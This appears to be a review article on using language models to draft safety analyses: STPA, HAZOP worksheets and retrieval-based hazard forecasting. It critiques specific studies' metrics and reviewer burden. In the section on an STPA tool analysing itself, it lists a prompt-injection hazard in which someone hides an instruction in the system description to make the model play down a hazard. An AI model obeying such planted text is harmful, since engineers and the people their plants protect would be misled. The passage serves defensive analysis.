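The 64% is the share of answers that contained some useful text, and many of those answers also contained errors. Counted by words, 35% of the output was correct and useful, and another 38% was correct but not useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise the study as finding less than half of the output correct, which understates the result, because those two shares add up to 73%.

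In one case, a reviewer had to separate a correct answer from a false explanation. When asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the water, ChatGPT correctly said no, but explained that the valve doesn't affect the water temperature. In fact, the incoming water can cool the tank. An engineer who accepted the false explanation might not worry about a valve that stays shut.

The experts wrote the system description and the questions but never replied to an answer, so the experiment doesn't test feedback. It doesn't measure omissions either, because the researchers generated the questions from the STPA guide words and ChatGPT only had to judge causes already on their list. The researchers also told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events. In trial runs without that sentence, it had mentioned some, such as water freezing in the tank. The sentence kept the answers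 on topic but removed the model's best chance of pointing out something the experts had left out.

Diemert and Weber report that reading ChatGPT's reasons, even bad ones, made them think harder about the system and gave them ideas that weren't in the answers. Their scores don't measure this benefit.

### One question, several questions or a dialogue

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of dividing the work:

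- **One-off:** the expert names the system and the method, and ChatGPT does the whole analysis.
- **Repeated:** the expert prompts ChatGPT for each step in turn but doesn't question its answers.
- **Two-way:** the expert studies each answer, adds domain knowledge and bases the next question on the result.

Qi and colleagues applied all three to an automatic emergency brake for cars and to a system that adjusts electricity demand. Human experts had already published STPA results for both, so the team could see which unsafe control actions ChatGPT had missed.

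With one-off questioning, ChatGPT found some new ones but missed part of the published list. With either of the other approaches, it found everything on the list and more, and two-way questioning did best. Since nobody corrected the answers in the repeated approach, expert feedback can't be what closed the gap with the published list. Going step by step was apparently enough. (Qi and colleagues nevertheless rate that approach as identifying hazards only "partially", presumably because two-way questioning found more.)

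The extra findings from the two-way approach are harder to attribute to ChatGPT alone, because the experts put their own knowledge into the questions. The claim that such collaboration may outperform human experts therefore compares experts using ChatGPT with experts working without it. The approach also needed the most skill and time, although Qi and colleagues estimated these only as low, middle or high. Comparing the results with the published reference list can't reveal hazards that both the list's authors and ChatGPT missed.

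In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues tried three prompts on each of 38 commands in the electricity system: a plain question, a prompt with general advice such as "You are a safety expert", and a template that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action. The template raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points over the plain question and six over the general prompt, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command than the general prompt. A reviewer would have less to delete from a draft made with the template, but probably more to add. They tested only one template, so another might avoid this trade-off.

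Qi and colleagues found no significant effect of system complexity, whereas Diemert and Weber saw errors rise steeply with it. The results don't really conflict, because Qi and colleagues had only five commands in their simplest group and could easily have missed a difference.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in *Safety Science* by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas that tested ChatGPT on STPA. They report that the study found about half of the output correct, which would leave an expert to repair or replace the other half.

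### Twenty-two rounds of correction

Unlike these studies, *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (Thomas, 2024) looks closely at what happens when an expert corrects the same answer repeatedly. In one session, ChatGPT was given the whole *STPA Handbook* and asked to list losses and hazards for a telecommunications satellite. It first listed component failures, such as a faulty thermal control system, which the handbook doesn't count as hazards. After a correction, it listed more component failures, with an assurance that they followed the guidelines.

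The session took 22 rounds and about two hours, and ended with two one-sentence hazards. Earlier human analyses of a satellite list three hazards, and ChatGPT missed part of that list in every round. Thomas estimates that a person new to STPA typically needs 20 to 30 minutes of learning, then 10 to 20 minutes and one to three rounds of review for the same task.

The expert could ask ChatGPT for any change, but it fixed only the errors he pointed out, not related ones. It also broke handbook rules after he had reminded it of them. General explanations of what was wrong had little effect. Dictating the exact words worked, but that has little advantage over writing the hazard oneself.

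This was one session on one system, with deliberately simple prompts and a 2024 model. The figures for human learners come from experience, not a parallel trial. Current models probably follow the handbook's format far better. The more lasting worry is that most of the wrong answers would look reasonable to someone who doesn't know STPA well, and others had recommended ChatGPT to beginners as a shortcut.

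Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found a related weakness when they had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA alone. Both failed to build on their earlier outputs. STPA depends on the connections between its steps, since every unsafe control action must trace back to a hazard and every hazard to a loss.

### Accepting and rejecting generated items

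One remedy is to give the model less freedom. In Hong, Timperley and Kästner's *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a language model works through a checklist for each command (absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early). Practitioners then decide which results call for a design change.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues built this division of labour into a free software package. Engineers define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. The model receives the diagram as an image and drafts unsafe control actions. An engineer dismisses the bad ones and adds her own. The model then drafts loss scenarios, which she reviews the same way. The software stores each item with its links, so she can trace a requirement back to the loss that justifies it.

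They tested the drafts on an aircraft braking system from the handbook. GPT-4o generated 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, and reviewers familiar with STPA sorted them into Diemert and Weber's three categories. The reviewers marked 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the loss scenarios as correct and useful.

The second number is much too high. The prompt's list of hazards included some that the handbook uses to illustrate other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear plant, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concerned hazards from outside the braking example. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection." The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the study defines an item as incorrect if it doesn't pertain to the system or its environment. If those 22 are counted as incorrect, 27 of the 50 scenarios are useful, or 54%.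 Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the ratings on the ground that a loss scenario may link directly to a hazard. That is true, but the hazards in these scenarios belong to other systems. If an engineer accepted items as readily as these reviewers did, the accept button would offer little protection.

The study doesn't measure how many unsafe control actions the model omitted. The model wrote 50 because the prompt asked for 50, and nobody checked whether they covered every command in the diagram.

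The researchers gave the model 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook and asked whether each pair belonged together. It found every link the handbook lists, and its only mistakes were extra links. For a radiation therapy machine, half of the links it proposed weren't in the handbook, but some of these looked right. For instance, the handbook doesn't link the exposure of a non-patient to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". A reviewer could confirm this gap in the experts' reference answer in seconds.

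### Checkpoints before the first hazard

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, places the expert's first review earlier in the process. Its Hazard Identification Tool is for hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a broader procedure than STPA. According to SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, an abstract of the work, the tool first expands a short description of the system and adds a list of requirements. It generates possible hazards only after an engineer has reviewed both. To find safety knowledge for the prompt, the model drafts an imaginary document that would answer the question, and the program searches for real documents like it.

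A sister tool, AS-PHALT, follows the same plan. As Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* explains, the engineer can adjust the system description, then remove duplicates and flag irrelevant items in a structured hazard list. The tool then proposes ratings for severity, exposure, probability and avoidability, and calculates a safety integrity level, a counterpart to the performance levels used for machines. Fraunhofer IKS's *AS-PHALT* describes the tool as a proof of concept.

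The early checkpoint is a good idea because one mistake in the description can affect dozens of hazards. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety engineering support through generative AI and large language models* describes a test case in which a robot arm assembles parts alongside a person while a mobile robot delivers components and a camera secures the area. If the description wrongly put the arm behind a fence, the model would be unlikely to list collisions with the worker. An engineer can correct that in one line before the model lists any hazards. But the checkpoint also makes her responsible for what the description leaves out. If she forgets that someone has to clean the camera, the structured list that follows will look complete even though that task is missing.

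Fraunhofer did compare completeness, and its workflow's results were less complete than those experts reached without it. The workflow produced better hazards than an ordinary language model and took less expert effort than a traditional workshop. The abstract gives no figures and calls the use case limited, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. Still, the tool's own developers make the important admission that the workflow saved effort but missed hazards, even with retrieval and several reviews.

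Small tests like this are typical of the field. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark built from real industrial HARA documents, describes earlier work with language models as mainly case studies or accounts of particular systems.

### STPA applied to the tool and its user

An engineer and a language model also form a control loop, in which the engineer sends instructions and corrections and the model returns results and assurances. Thomas ended his 2024 presentation by applying STPA to this loop. One unsafe control action is that the expert doesn't correct wrong or incomplete results. His loss scenarios include an expert who receives so much text that she relies on rules of thumb, and one who knows the typical mistakes of human beginners but not those of a model. In a third scenario, an expert sees ChatGPT list the common mistakes accurately and concludes that it has avoided them.

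Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, turn the idea into working software. They write that earlier research analysed only the target system, never the tool. This overlooks Thomas, though they go much further than he did. They applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools as a class and derived eight rules for running one, such as logging every call to the model and recording its exact version. Another 21 rules cover how the model should write an analysis. All 29 go into the prompt, and code enforces many of them.

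In the tool, the model freely drafts the losses, hazards and control structure. A conventional program then creates four slots for each command, one for each way the command can go wrong. The model has to fill every slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. In interactive mode, the engineer can review, add or revise items after every step.

Eight validators then check the finished text. They flag vague words such as "adequate" or "timely", standards that aren't on a reference list, missing confidence ratings, and boasts such as "certification-ready". These checks take little effort and are consistent, but they mostly concern form. For example, "The controller SHALL switch off the heater within two seconds of a reading of 85 °C" is specific and measurable and names who is responsible, but it wouldn't prevent overheating if the thermometer sat next to the cold inlet and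 read too low.

The tool can also run the same analysis on several models and report where they disagree. To decide whether two entries match, it removes common words and calculates

similarity = words in both entries ÷ distinct words in either.

A pair with a score above 0.4 can count as a match. If one model writes "heater overheats water" and another writes "water leaves tank scalding hot", the phrases share one word out of seven and score 0.14, so the tool reports a disagreement about what is practically the same hazard. Tetteh and colleagues checked how often this happens by comparing the method with one that scores similarity of meaning.

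| Entries that match | By shared words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 26% | 87% |
| Hazards | 20% | 71% |
| Controllers | 75% | 79% |
| Unsafe control actions | 22% | 75% |
| Safety constraints | 16% | 58% |

They treat the right-hand column as an upper bound. Even so, many of the disagreements the engineer sees are probably differences in wording, and she has to read them all to find the real ones. Agreement doesn't prove much either, since several models can overlook the same hazard.

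The last control is an export gate. The tool blocks the PDF and email versions unless the validators find no errors or the engineer writes a justification, which the tool keeps on record. It always saves the plain-text version so that the engineer can repair a failed analysis. But the gate doesn't require anyone to have read the analysis. In unattended mode, the tool can export a draft as a PDF without human review if the draft passes all the validators.

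When the tool analysed itself with two Claude models, it listed hazards that an engineer might well forget:

- Confidential details of the product reach the model's supplier or stay in a log.
- Someone hides an instruction in the system description that makes the model play down a hazard.
- Details from an earlier client's analysis end up in the current one.
- The text cites a standard that doesn't exist or belongs to another industry.
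- A failed analysis goes out as if it had passed.
- Links between entries break, so a reviewer can't see gaps in coverage.
- One run appears stable although another run would give different results.

The tool's analysis of itself also identified a hazard: matching entries by their wording would misrepresent how far models agree and misdirect the reviewer's attention. Its makers have only partly fixed this, as the deployed version still matches entries by shared words.

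Tetteh and colleagues present the self-analysis as evidence that their rules are sound, because the two Claude models recovered all eight of the rules for running the tool. But those rules were in the prompt, including instructions such as "Surface a UCA for" a particular failure (UCA stands for unsafe control action). Iyenghar's prompts had the same kind of leakage. Leakage doesn't fully explain the result, since a weaker pair of models raised six of the eight topics in one run without the rules in the prompt, and the rules almost never appeared in analyses of ordinary hardware. The fairest reading is that the hazards are real and fairly easy to find, and that the perfect score means little.

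The evidence for the 21 writing rules is better. On 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation, the rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The rules therefore improve the model's conduct, but these results don't show whether they help it find more hazards, and no safety engineers independently assessed the analyses.

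The tool's slot counts suggest that a model may leave commands out of the control structure diagram. On the same three systems (an emergency brake, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones), GPT-4o produced an average of 45 slots for unsafe control actions and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Each command gets four slots, so the averages correspond to about 11 and 46 commands per control structure. Some of Claude's extra commands may be trivial or duplicates, and nobody can tell without a reference analysis. But the program treats an analysis as complete when every slot is full, and it creates slots only for commands that the model has put in the diagram. If the draft for the water heater leaves out the resident who turns up the thermostat, no empty slot will reveal the omission. The engineer has to notice it in the diagram before the program creates the first slot.

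## HAZOP worksheets for chemical plants: how much of the draft is valid

A HAZOP team works from the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) that the plant's designers have already drawn, so it doesn't need the control diagram that STPA starts from. The P&ID shows the vessels, pipes, valves and instruments, with a tag for each item. The team divides the drawing into sections called nodes, then combines parameters such as flow or temperature with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to get deviations such as "more temperature". For each deviation, the team records the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards.

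Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries developed HAZOP in the 1960s, according to the review *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026). The method is thorough but slow. According to Elhosary and Moselhi's *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in HAZOP Studies and Reports*, a study of a typical chemical process takes one to eight weeks, and plants with more than 200 diagrams take much longer. Many rows repeat what the team has already said about a similar pump or heat exchanger, so it is tempting to have a model fill in the table within minutes.

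### One row about a furnace

The row below comes from the HAZOP of an ammonia plant that exists only as a design. In *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026), AI agents designed the plant and drafted the HAZOP. The plant's furnace heats metal tubes in which natural gas reacts with steam.

| Field | Entry, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Node | The section with the reformer furnace |
| Guide word and parameter | More, temperature |
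| Deviation | The tubes get hotter than intended |
| Cause | The temperature controller reads low, or the fuel pressure control fails, and the furnace burns too much fuel |
| Consequence | The tubes exceed their design temperature and rupture |
| Safeguards | A high-temperature alarm (not credited); the temperature controller correcting the fuel pressure |
| Risk | High for people and for equipment |
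| Actions | A burner management system; an independent trip and a measurement of the tubes' surface temperature |

The main engineering judgement in this row is to mark the alarm "not credited", meaning that the agents didn't count it as protection. The alarm gets its reading from the same control loop that may have failed. If the instrument reads 100 degrees too low, the controller adds fuel and the alarm stays silent. The agents therefore asked for an independent trip.

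The other safeguard has the same weakness, because a temperature controller can't correct the fuel pressure if its own false reading is the cause. The row has no note about this, at least in the shortened form that Schweidtmann prints. A reviewer would have to trace the loop on the drawing to notice it.

A team can do this better than one reader because no single person has all the relevant facts. The control engineer knows which instruments share a transmitter. An operator may know that the alarm goes off twice a night and that everyone silences it, and a maintenance technician may know that the sensor drifts low with age. Of these facts, the P&ID shows only the shared transmitter. The 2026 review similarly states that judging whether a cause is credible or a safeguard adequate depends on operating history, maintenance and local procedures as well as general knowledge of hazards.

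### Four models and one drawing

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) removed the human team entirely. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same P&ID and prompt, and each model produced worksheets dozens of pages long. They compared these with a worksheet prepared by experts. They scored similarity and computing cost, then the validity of the scenarios and the diversity of the safeguards.

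All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19–37% of their scenarios were semantically valid, meaning that both the content and the wording were sound.

The similarity score is an F1 score, but it has little to do with the share of real hazards found. It measures how closely one text resembles another, and a row can resemble a correct one while getting the physics backwards. Take these two invented entries:

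- Temperature transmitter reads low, controller raises fuel, tubes overheat.
- Temperature transmitter reads high, controller raises fuel, tubes overheat.

The two statements share eight of their nine words, so a simple word-matching F1 would be 89%. But the second is wrong, since a controller that receives a high reading cuts the fuel. Wrong statements are especially likely to match correct ones closely in HAZOP worksheets, which use a small, repetitive vocabulary, so a similarity score of 86% provides almost no reassurance about safety.

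Gemini produced the most scenarios of the four models, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. At the study's validity rates, about 7 to 13 of those would be valid. Llama was the cheapest, at 1.1 cents per worksheet, so nearly all the cost of using such drafts is in checking them.

How bad the 19–37% figure is depends on what counted as "valid". If scenarios were rejected because the reference worksheet lacked them, some could be real hazards that the experts missed, and another expert team might have written a different reference. Lee and colleagues treat the low rate as a weakness of the models, and call for better prompts, training on process safety and stronger reasoning. Like precision, the rate measures the share of generated rows that are valid, not how many hazards the models missed.

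The models' safeguards leaned heavily towards procedures, such as inspections, training and instructions to operators. These are rarely wrong, but they work only if a person does the right thing in time. Another row from the ammonia plant has an automatic safeguard. If the fan that draws air through the furnace stops, hot gas and flames can escape through the openings and burn people on the platforms. An interlock detects the high pressure and closes the fuel valves, and with it in place the agents lowered the risk rating from high to medium. If a draft proposed "operators to monitor furnace pressure" instead, a reviewer would find no false statement to strike out and would have to think of the interlock herself.

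All four models are now old. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and several generations have followed it, so 19–37% is not a reliable rate for current models. The gap between wording and validity will stay relevant longer, because better models will write even more convincing worksheets whether or not the content improves as much.

### Better prompts, smaller steps and old records

Lee and colleagues used one standard prompt, so more careful prompting might have produced better results. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tried more careful prompting on a portable system for producing water. They split the task over several prompts, added worked examples, and had the model reason in stages. For this they used chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, and atom of thought, which breaks a question into small self-contained ones. System experts then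 reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Including coverage was sensible because it makes the experts look for what is missing. Fulford and colleagues present the technique as a way to support the early stages of hazard identification, and they still advise caution.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, by Liang and Sin at the Technical University of Denmark, describes a multi-step workflow that generates the table, from deviations and causes to safeguards and recommendations. It writes about 200 rows in 20 minutes, and is meant to let engineers spend their time on critical review instead of typing. The conference abstract doesn't name the models. Because few industrial HAZOPs are available as reference answers, Liang and Sin rely on comparisons between workflows and on experts' qualitative opinions. This evidence doesn't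 establish what share of the rows is valid, although the workflow's speed is well established.

A commercial attempt shows how far prompting alone can go. David Jamieson's consultancy, Salus Technical, built a tool called HAZOP.AI in a five-day sprint. Jamieson explains in *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* that the tool drew on a database of past HAZOPs, incidents and good practice. It worked in small steps, such as listing the equipment or finding the causes of a past incident, with an independent check on the results. The quality improved greatly during the week, but some hallucination always remained. The model would give failure modes that weren't credible or draw conclusions that the information provided couldn't support.

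Jamieson says more than 150 companies signed up for a trial. Their biggest complaint was having to type in every piece of equipment, not hallucination. Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur later reviewed 18 products in *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (2024) and found only two that used AI, HAZOP.AI and a Norwegian tool that reasons from a model of how the plant works. They report that Salus had halted development. Accuracy fell when users departed from the supplied examples, and the tool suited small jobs better than large ones.

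Elhosary and Moselhi propose filling in the table from old records. They ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by meaning, on 1,574 HAZOP records from an oil pump station in Turkey. It sorted the causes into 13 groups, which the researchers named and checked against known hazards. The finished system would enter the most common causes for each node in the table before the team met, and a multimodal model such as Gemini would describe the equipment from the drawing. So far they have tested only the grouping of causes.

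This approach should produce fewer invented entries, since every entry derives from something a team once wrote, but it is weak on rare causes. Valve failures account for 754 of the 1,574 records, almost half, while omitted or wrong operations account for 43. Another 32 records fitted no group. A table that ranks causes by likelihood will put the valve failures the team would have thought of anyway at the top, and will put the unusual causes, where a reminder would help most, at the bottom or leave them out. Elhosary and Moselhi also intend to rank consequences by severity, which would help if the rare cause is in the records.

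### What 90% accuracy leaves behind

To estimate how much a human reviewer would repair, suppose a model writes 200 rows, as in the Danish workflow, with the validity rates that Lee and colleagues measured. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 90% of the invalid rows and never rejects a valid one. The figures below are illustrative, because they combine two different systems and assume the reviewer's performance.

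| | 19% of rows valid | 37% of rows valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid rows | 38 | 74 |
| Invalid rows | 162 | 126 |
| Invalid rows the reviewer catches | about 146 | about 113 |
| Invalid rows she accepts | about 16 | about 13 |
| All accepted rows | about 54 | about 87 |
| Share of accepted rows that are wrong | 30% | 15% |

The reviewer removes well over a hundred bad rows and still signs a worksheet in which between one row in seven and one in three is wrong. The result follows from the low starting point. If v is the share of valid rows and c the share of invalid rows she catches, then

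wrong share of accepted rows = (1 − v)(1 − c) ÷ [v + (1 − v)(1 − c)].

To get the share of accepted rows that are wrong down to 5%, the reviewer would have to catch about 97% of the invalid rows in the better draft and 99% in the worse one. Improving the model helps far more than making the reviewer more vigilant. If 90% of the rows were valid and she still caught 90% of the invalid ones, only 2 of the 182 accepted rows would be wrong, about 1%.

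A real reviewer also rejects some valid rows. If she rejected one in ten, she would delete between four and seven real hazards and create omissions that weren't in the draft.

A draft that takes twenty minutes to produce can also take her more than a working day to review. At three minutes per row, 200 rows take ten hours, and she would spend six to eight of those on invalid rows. Three minutes is a tight estimate for a row like the one about the furnace, where she has to trace a control loop.

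These figures don't account for hazards the model left out, which readers of a finished draft are less likely to look for. Even if the reviewer caught every invalid row, the worksheet would still cover only what the 38 or 74 valid rows describe.

### The case for using the drafts

Supporters reply that a draft doesn't have to be right to save work. The strongest version of this claim concerns a different use of the model, described in *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models*, a webinar by Kenexis, which sells HAZOP software. The team holds its discussion as usual while a program transcribes it, and a language model then turns the transcript into the worksheet. Kenexis claims that this cuts study time by more than 50% and produces documentation that is at least as good.

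The number comes from a vendor's own case study, but the division of labour is good. The people in the meeting identify the hazards, so the validity rates for machine-written scenarios don't apply. The model may still misreport or omit what someone said, so the participants need to read the result while they remember the discussion. They can spot a misquotation of themselves much more easily than they can judge a stranger's claim about a control loop.

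Drafts can also widen the discussion. Besides a partly filled table, HAZOP.AI gave the chair a list of relevant past incidents and questions to raise. A fairly low validity rate is tolerable for questions, because a bad one takes up perhaps a minute of the team's time, whereas a bad row may stay in the plant's safety documents for years. The 2026 review describes a similar role for AI in checking that the team hasn't skipped a combination of guide word and parameter, or in flagging two similar pumps with different safeguards. It opposes letting a language model assign risk ratings or approve safeguards on its own. According to the review, most tools in this area are still concepts, prototypes or limited pilots.

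The third reply is that the models have been working from poor input. Lee and colleagues' models received a drawing, and Jamieson's users typed their equipment in by hand. *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)* (2025) describes a better way to supply this information. A program converts a P&ID from DEXPI, a standard file format for such drawings, into a graph of each item and its connections. When an engineer asks a question, the program retrieves the relevant part of the graph and adds it to the prompt. This is meant to reduce hallucination, and the paper lists AI-assisted HAZOP among its future uses.

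A later system of this kind, ChatP&ID, can flag apparent omissions in a drawing. In an example in *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026), the model lists two pumps and two heat exchangers with design pressures of up to 60 bar for which pressure relief is "missing or unclear". It also flags unexplained fluid codes and a lack of clear isolation points on major equipment. These are useful leads, but the model then recommends installing relief devices on all high-pressure equipment. An engineer would first check whether a relief valve elsewhere on the same line already protects the pumps.

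### Seventy-two scenarios that no team has discussed

Schweidtmann's ammonia plant project made the most extensive use of structured data, with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. The whole design is stored in linked files that refer to equipment by tag. AI agents drafted a HAZOP with 16 nodes and 72 scenarios for $11.83, almost half of which was spent on review by other agents. A conventional program looks up each risk level in a matrix, and every entry stays marked as proposed until a HAZOP team accepts it.

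No HAZOP team has met, so nobody knows what share of the 72 scenarios is valid. The two published rows are specific to the plant and consider engineered protection as well as alarms. This is encouraging, but two rows are far too few for an estimate.

It is just as uncertain whether the worksheet is complete. The ammonia plant's worksheet averages 4.5 scenarios per node, whereas the Turkish pump station's has 1,574 records for six nodes, or about 262 per node. The two studies probably count differently (one may give each cause its own record, for instance), and a long worksheet may be repetitive. A chemical engineer would still want to know why the ammonia plant needed so few scenarios.

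The reviewing agents found some real gaps across the design. For example, nobody had considered a burst tube in heat exchangers with a large pressure difference between the two sides. But these agents ran on the same model as the designers, so Schweidtmann doesn't count them as independent.

The linked files let programs check the design automatically, and Schweidtmann tested these checks by planting errors. The checks found all 19 errors that he wrote with the rules in mind, but only 4 of the 12 that a separate AI session wrote without seeing the rules. One of the four was a safety trip that shared a transmitter with the control loop it was meant to protect against, the same kind of flaw as the furnace alarm. Another was a hand-edited HAZOP risk level.

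Five of the 12 errors produced only a general notice that something had changed. One of these was a relief valve set to open above the design pressure of its vessel, too late to protect it. Three other errors produced no finding, including a valve altered so that it would open on failure. The checks also missed four other values that were implausible but consistent with the other files, such as a pressure ten times too high or too low. Even a plain contradiction between two files can go unreported if no rule covers it, as with the furnace's heat duty, which is 68,616 kW in its datasheet and 69,829 kW in the flowsheet. A reviewer therefore still has to look for such contradictions, and only an engineer who knows what a value should be can catch an error that is consistent with the other files.

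## Systems that look up records and store expert feedback

An engineer may learn the pressure at which a relief valve should open from a standard, an accident report or a colleague. Retrieval is meant to give a language model similar help by adding relevant documents to its prompt. Some developers also promise to store experts' corrections, so that a mistake one engineer fixes doesn't recur in a colleague's later analysis. Looking up old records helps in some tests, though less than one might hope. Hardly anyone has measured whether stored corrections improve later safety analyses.

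### One work plan in HARNESS

*HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, describes a system that forecasts hazards in dangerous work at US Department of Energy sites. The system stores 65,107 documents from 1990 to 2024, including incident reports, injury records and accounts of lessons learned. The longest document has more than 63,000 words.

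Suppose a planner submits a job to cut out a corroded pipe above a ceiling. HARNESS passes the plan along a chain of agents, programs that each use a language model for one part of the work. The first agent summarises the plan. A retrieval agent splits the request into smaller questions and rephrases them, perhaps as "cutting metal overhead" and "hot work near insulation". It converts each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches the store for passages with similar embeddings. It drops any with a similarity below 0.5, ranks the rest with a second model, and gives the best to GPT-4o.

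Other agents do the reasoning. One lists ways the job could fail, with causes and effects. Another extracts pairs of hazards and controls, such as fire and a fire watch, so that a matching program can check how well the controls cover the hazards. A third links the recommendations to laboratory policy and outside rules, and the last assembles the report and checks it for compliance. These checks cover only hazards already on the list, so they can reveal that a fire hazard has no fire watch but can't reveal a hazard that every agent missed.

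Suppose an expert reads the report and notices that it doesn't mention asbestos in the pipe's insulation. Das and colleagues promise an "adaptive learning loop" in which expert refinements improve later forecasts, but they don't specify how it works, and none of the agents they describe receives corrections. The asbestos comment could go into the store of incident records, a separate database, a prompt or the model's weights, and each choice would have different consequences. They also don't explain who would approve the comment or how a later search would find it.

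In a test of the system's embedding models with 100 questions about 15 incident documents, the best model led to correct answers 75% of the time. People also judged the records that six search methods returned for five work plans. The best method returned 23 relevant records among its 25 top results, five for each plan. Searching by the plan's title alone returned 22 relevant records, and plain similarity search returned 17.

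The best method's recall was only 24%, mostly because each search returned only five records. The scores imply about 19 relevant records per plan, so even a perfect search would have reached only 26%. The more serious limitation is that the 19 include only records that at least one of the six methods found. If all six missed a relevant report on asbestos, the omission didn't lower their recall.

GPT-4 graded 20 finished reports. It gave them an average of 5 out of 5 for accuracy but only 3 for completeness and 3 for specificity, because they missed some risks particular to the facility. The perfect accuracy score does not confirm that retrieval prevents unsupported claims, though Das and colleagues take it to. GPT-4 checked each report against its work plan, which is a poor source for verifying claims about past incidents, and the study had no reports written without retrieval for comparison.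 The low scores matter more here, since the expert is supposed to add facility-specific risks. The study left measuring how far experts agree with the system to future work.

*Enhancing Operational Safety via Agentic Dialogue* (Das, Elgedawy and colleagues, 2026), which shares five of the ten HARNESS authors, tests how well two models pick hazards from a fixed list for 213 work orders. A debate between agents gave a better F1 score than a single prompt on both models, and on GPT-4.1 a cooperative discussion found the largest share of the hazards. This is useful evidence about omissions, but the critics were other agents, so the experiment didn't test whether an expert's correction helps with the next work order.

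### Forestry machines and a railway example

HARNESS can draw on decades of records from the kind of site it serves. Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025) had much less material for *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, their study of self-driving forestry machines. A security problem in these machines can physically endanger people, because an attacker who takes control of a vehicle could drive it into someone.

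The project's documents were confidential, so the researchers ran a small model, Llama 2 7B, on local hardware. They gave it a store of 33 PDF files, which included a general industrial security standard (IEC 62443), a catalogue of attack techniques, project information and a finished railway risk assessment as an example.

Twelve safety and security experts, with two to thirty years of experience, tried the tool for 10 to 15 minutes each. They also judged a complete risk assessment it had generated. In their 65 prompts, the experts most often asked the tool to identify threats or "primary assets", the functions most in need of protection. They also asked for relevant EU directives, an explanation of the system, and an attack tree (a diagram of the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal). They reworded or expanded 23 prompts to get better answers. The study describes no way for the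 tool to reuse those improvements, and participants asked for it to keep track of at least the current conversation.

| Opinion | Experts (of 12) |
|---|---|
| The generated assessment is trustworthy | 0 |
| Parts of it are inaccurate | 8 |
| It lacks information that belongs there | 9 |
| Some parts are too generic | 5 |
| The threat actors, asset descriptions and possible attacks are correct | 7 |
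| It is useful and relevant overall | 6 |
| A model could usefully criticise an existing assessment | 9 |
| They would use the tool in their work | 10 |

Ten experts would use the tool even though none of them trusted its assessment. Most of them wanted it for other jobs, such as looking up information or checking their own work for gaps. An expert who has already written an assessment can ignore a bad suggestion and keep her own list. One participant saw some value even in the generic entries, because people concentrating on unusual risks "may miss the obvious things as well".

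Retrieval didn't supply the missing domain knowledge because it can only find what someone has written down and put in the store. Forestry has no cybersecurity standard of its own, so the store contained rules that apply to almost any industrial system. The assessment's faults reflected this gap. Its attack tree included "unauthorized users" in general but no attacker with a reason to target a forestry machine. Its list of assets mixed functions with physical components, and its risk scores looked arbitrary to the experts.

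Llama 2 is long obsolete, and a current model would almost certainly write a better assessment from the same 33 files, but it would still lack information that isn't in them. The study also doesn't compare the final tool with the same model without the files, so it can't show how much the files helped.

### Human analysts who added no risks

*Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024) used a better store of records, made up of more than 50 finished risk analyses from an Italian security company. The models it tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now outdated, but it is one of the few studies to compare retrieval, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and human analysts on the same cases.

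Each case was a short scenario from a risk interview. In one, a company's own programmers had written a log-in application and released it without testing. A correct answer named a threat (here an asynchronous attack) and a vulnerability (untested software) from the tables of an Italian security standard. Three experienced reviewers marked the answers. If an answer included a real risk that the finished analysis had missed, the reviewers could add it to the reference answer.

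| | Precision | Recall | Judgements that it added a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 83% | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 with retrieval | 47% | 100% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4 with retrieval | 49% | 92% | 37% |
| Human analysts | 89% | 89% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 with retrieval had a recall of 100% because it reported a risk in every scenario. Its accuracy, which also counts safe scenarios correctly identified as safe, was exactly the same as its precision. With a recall of 100%, that is possible only if the model never identified a safe scenario correctly.

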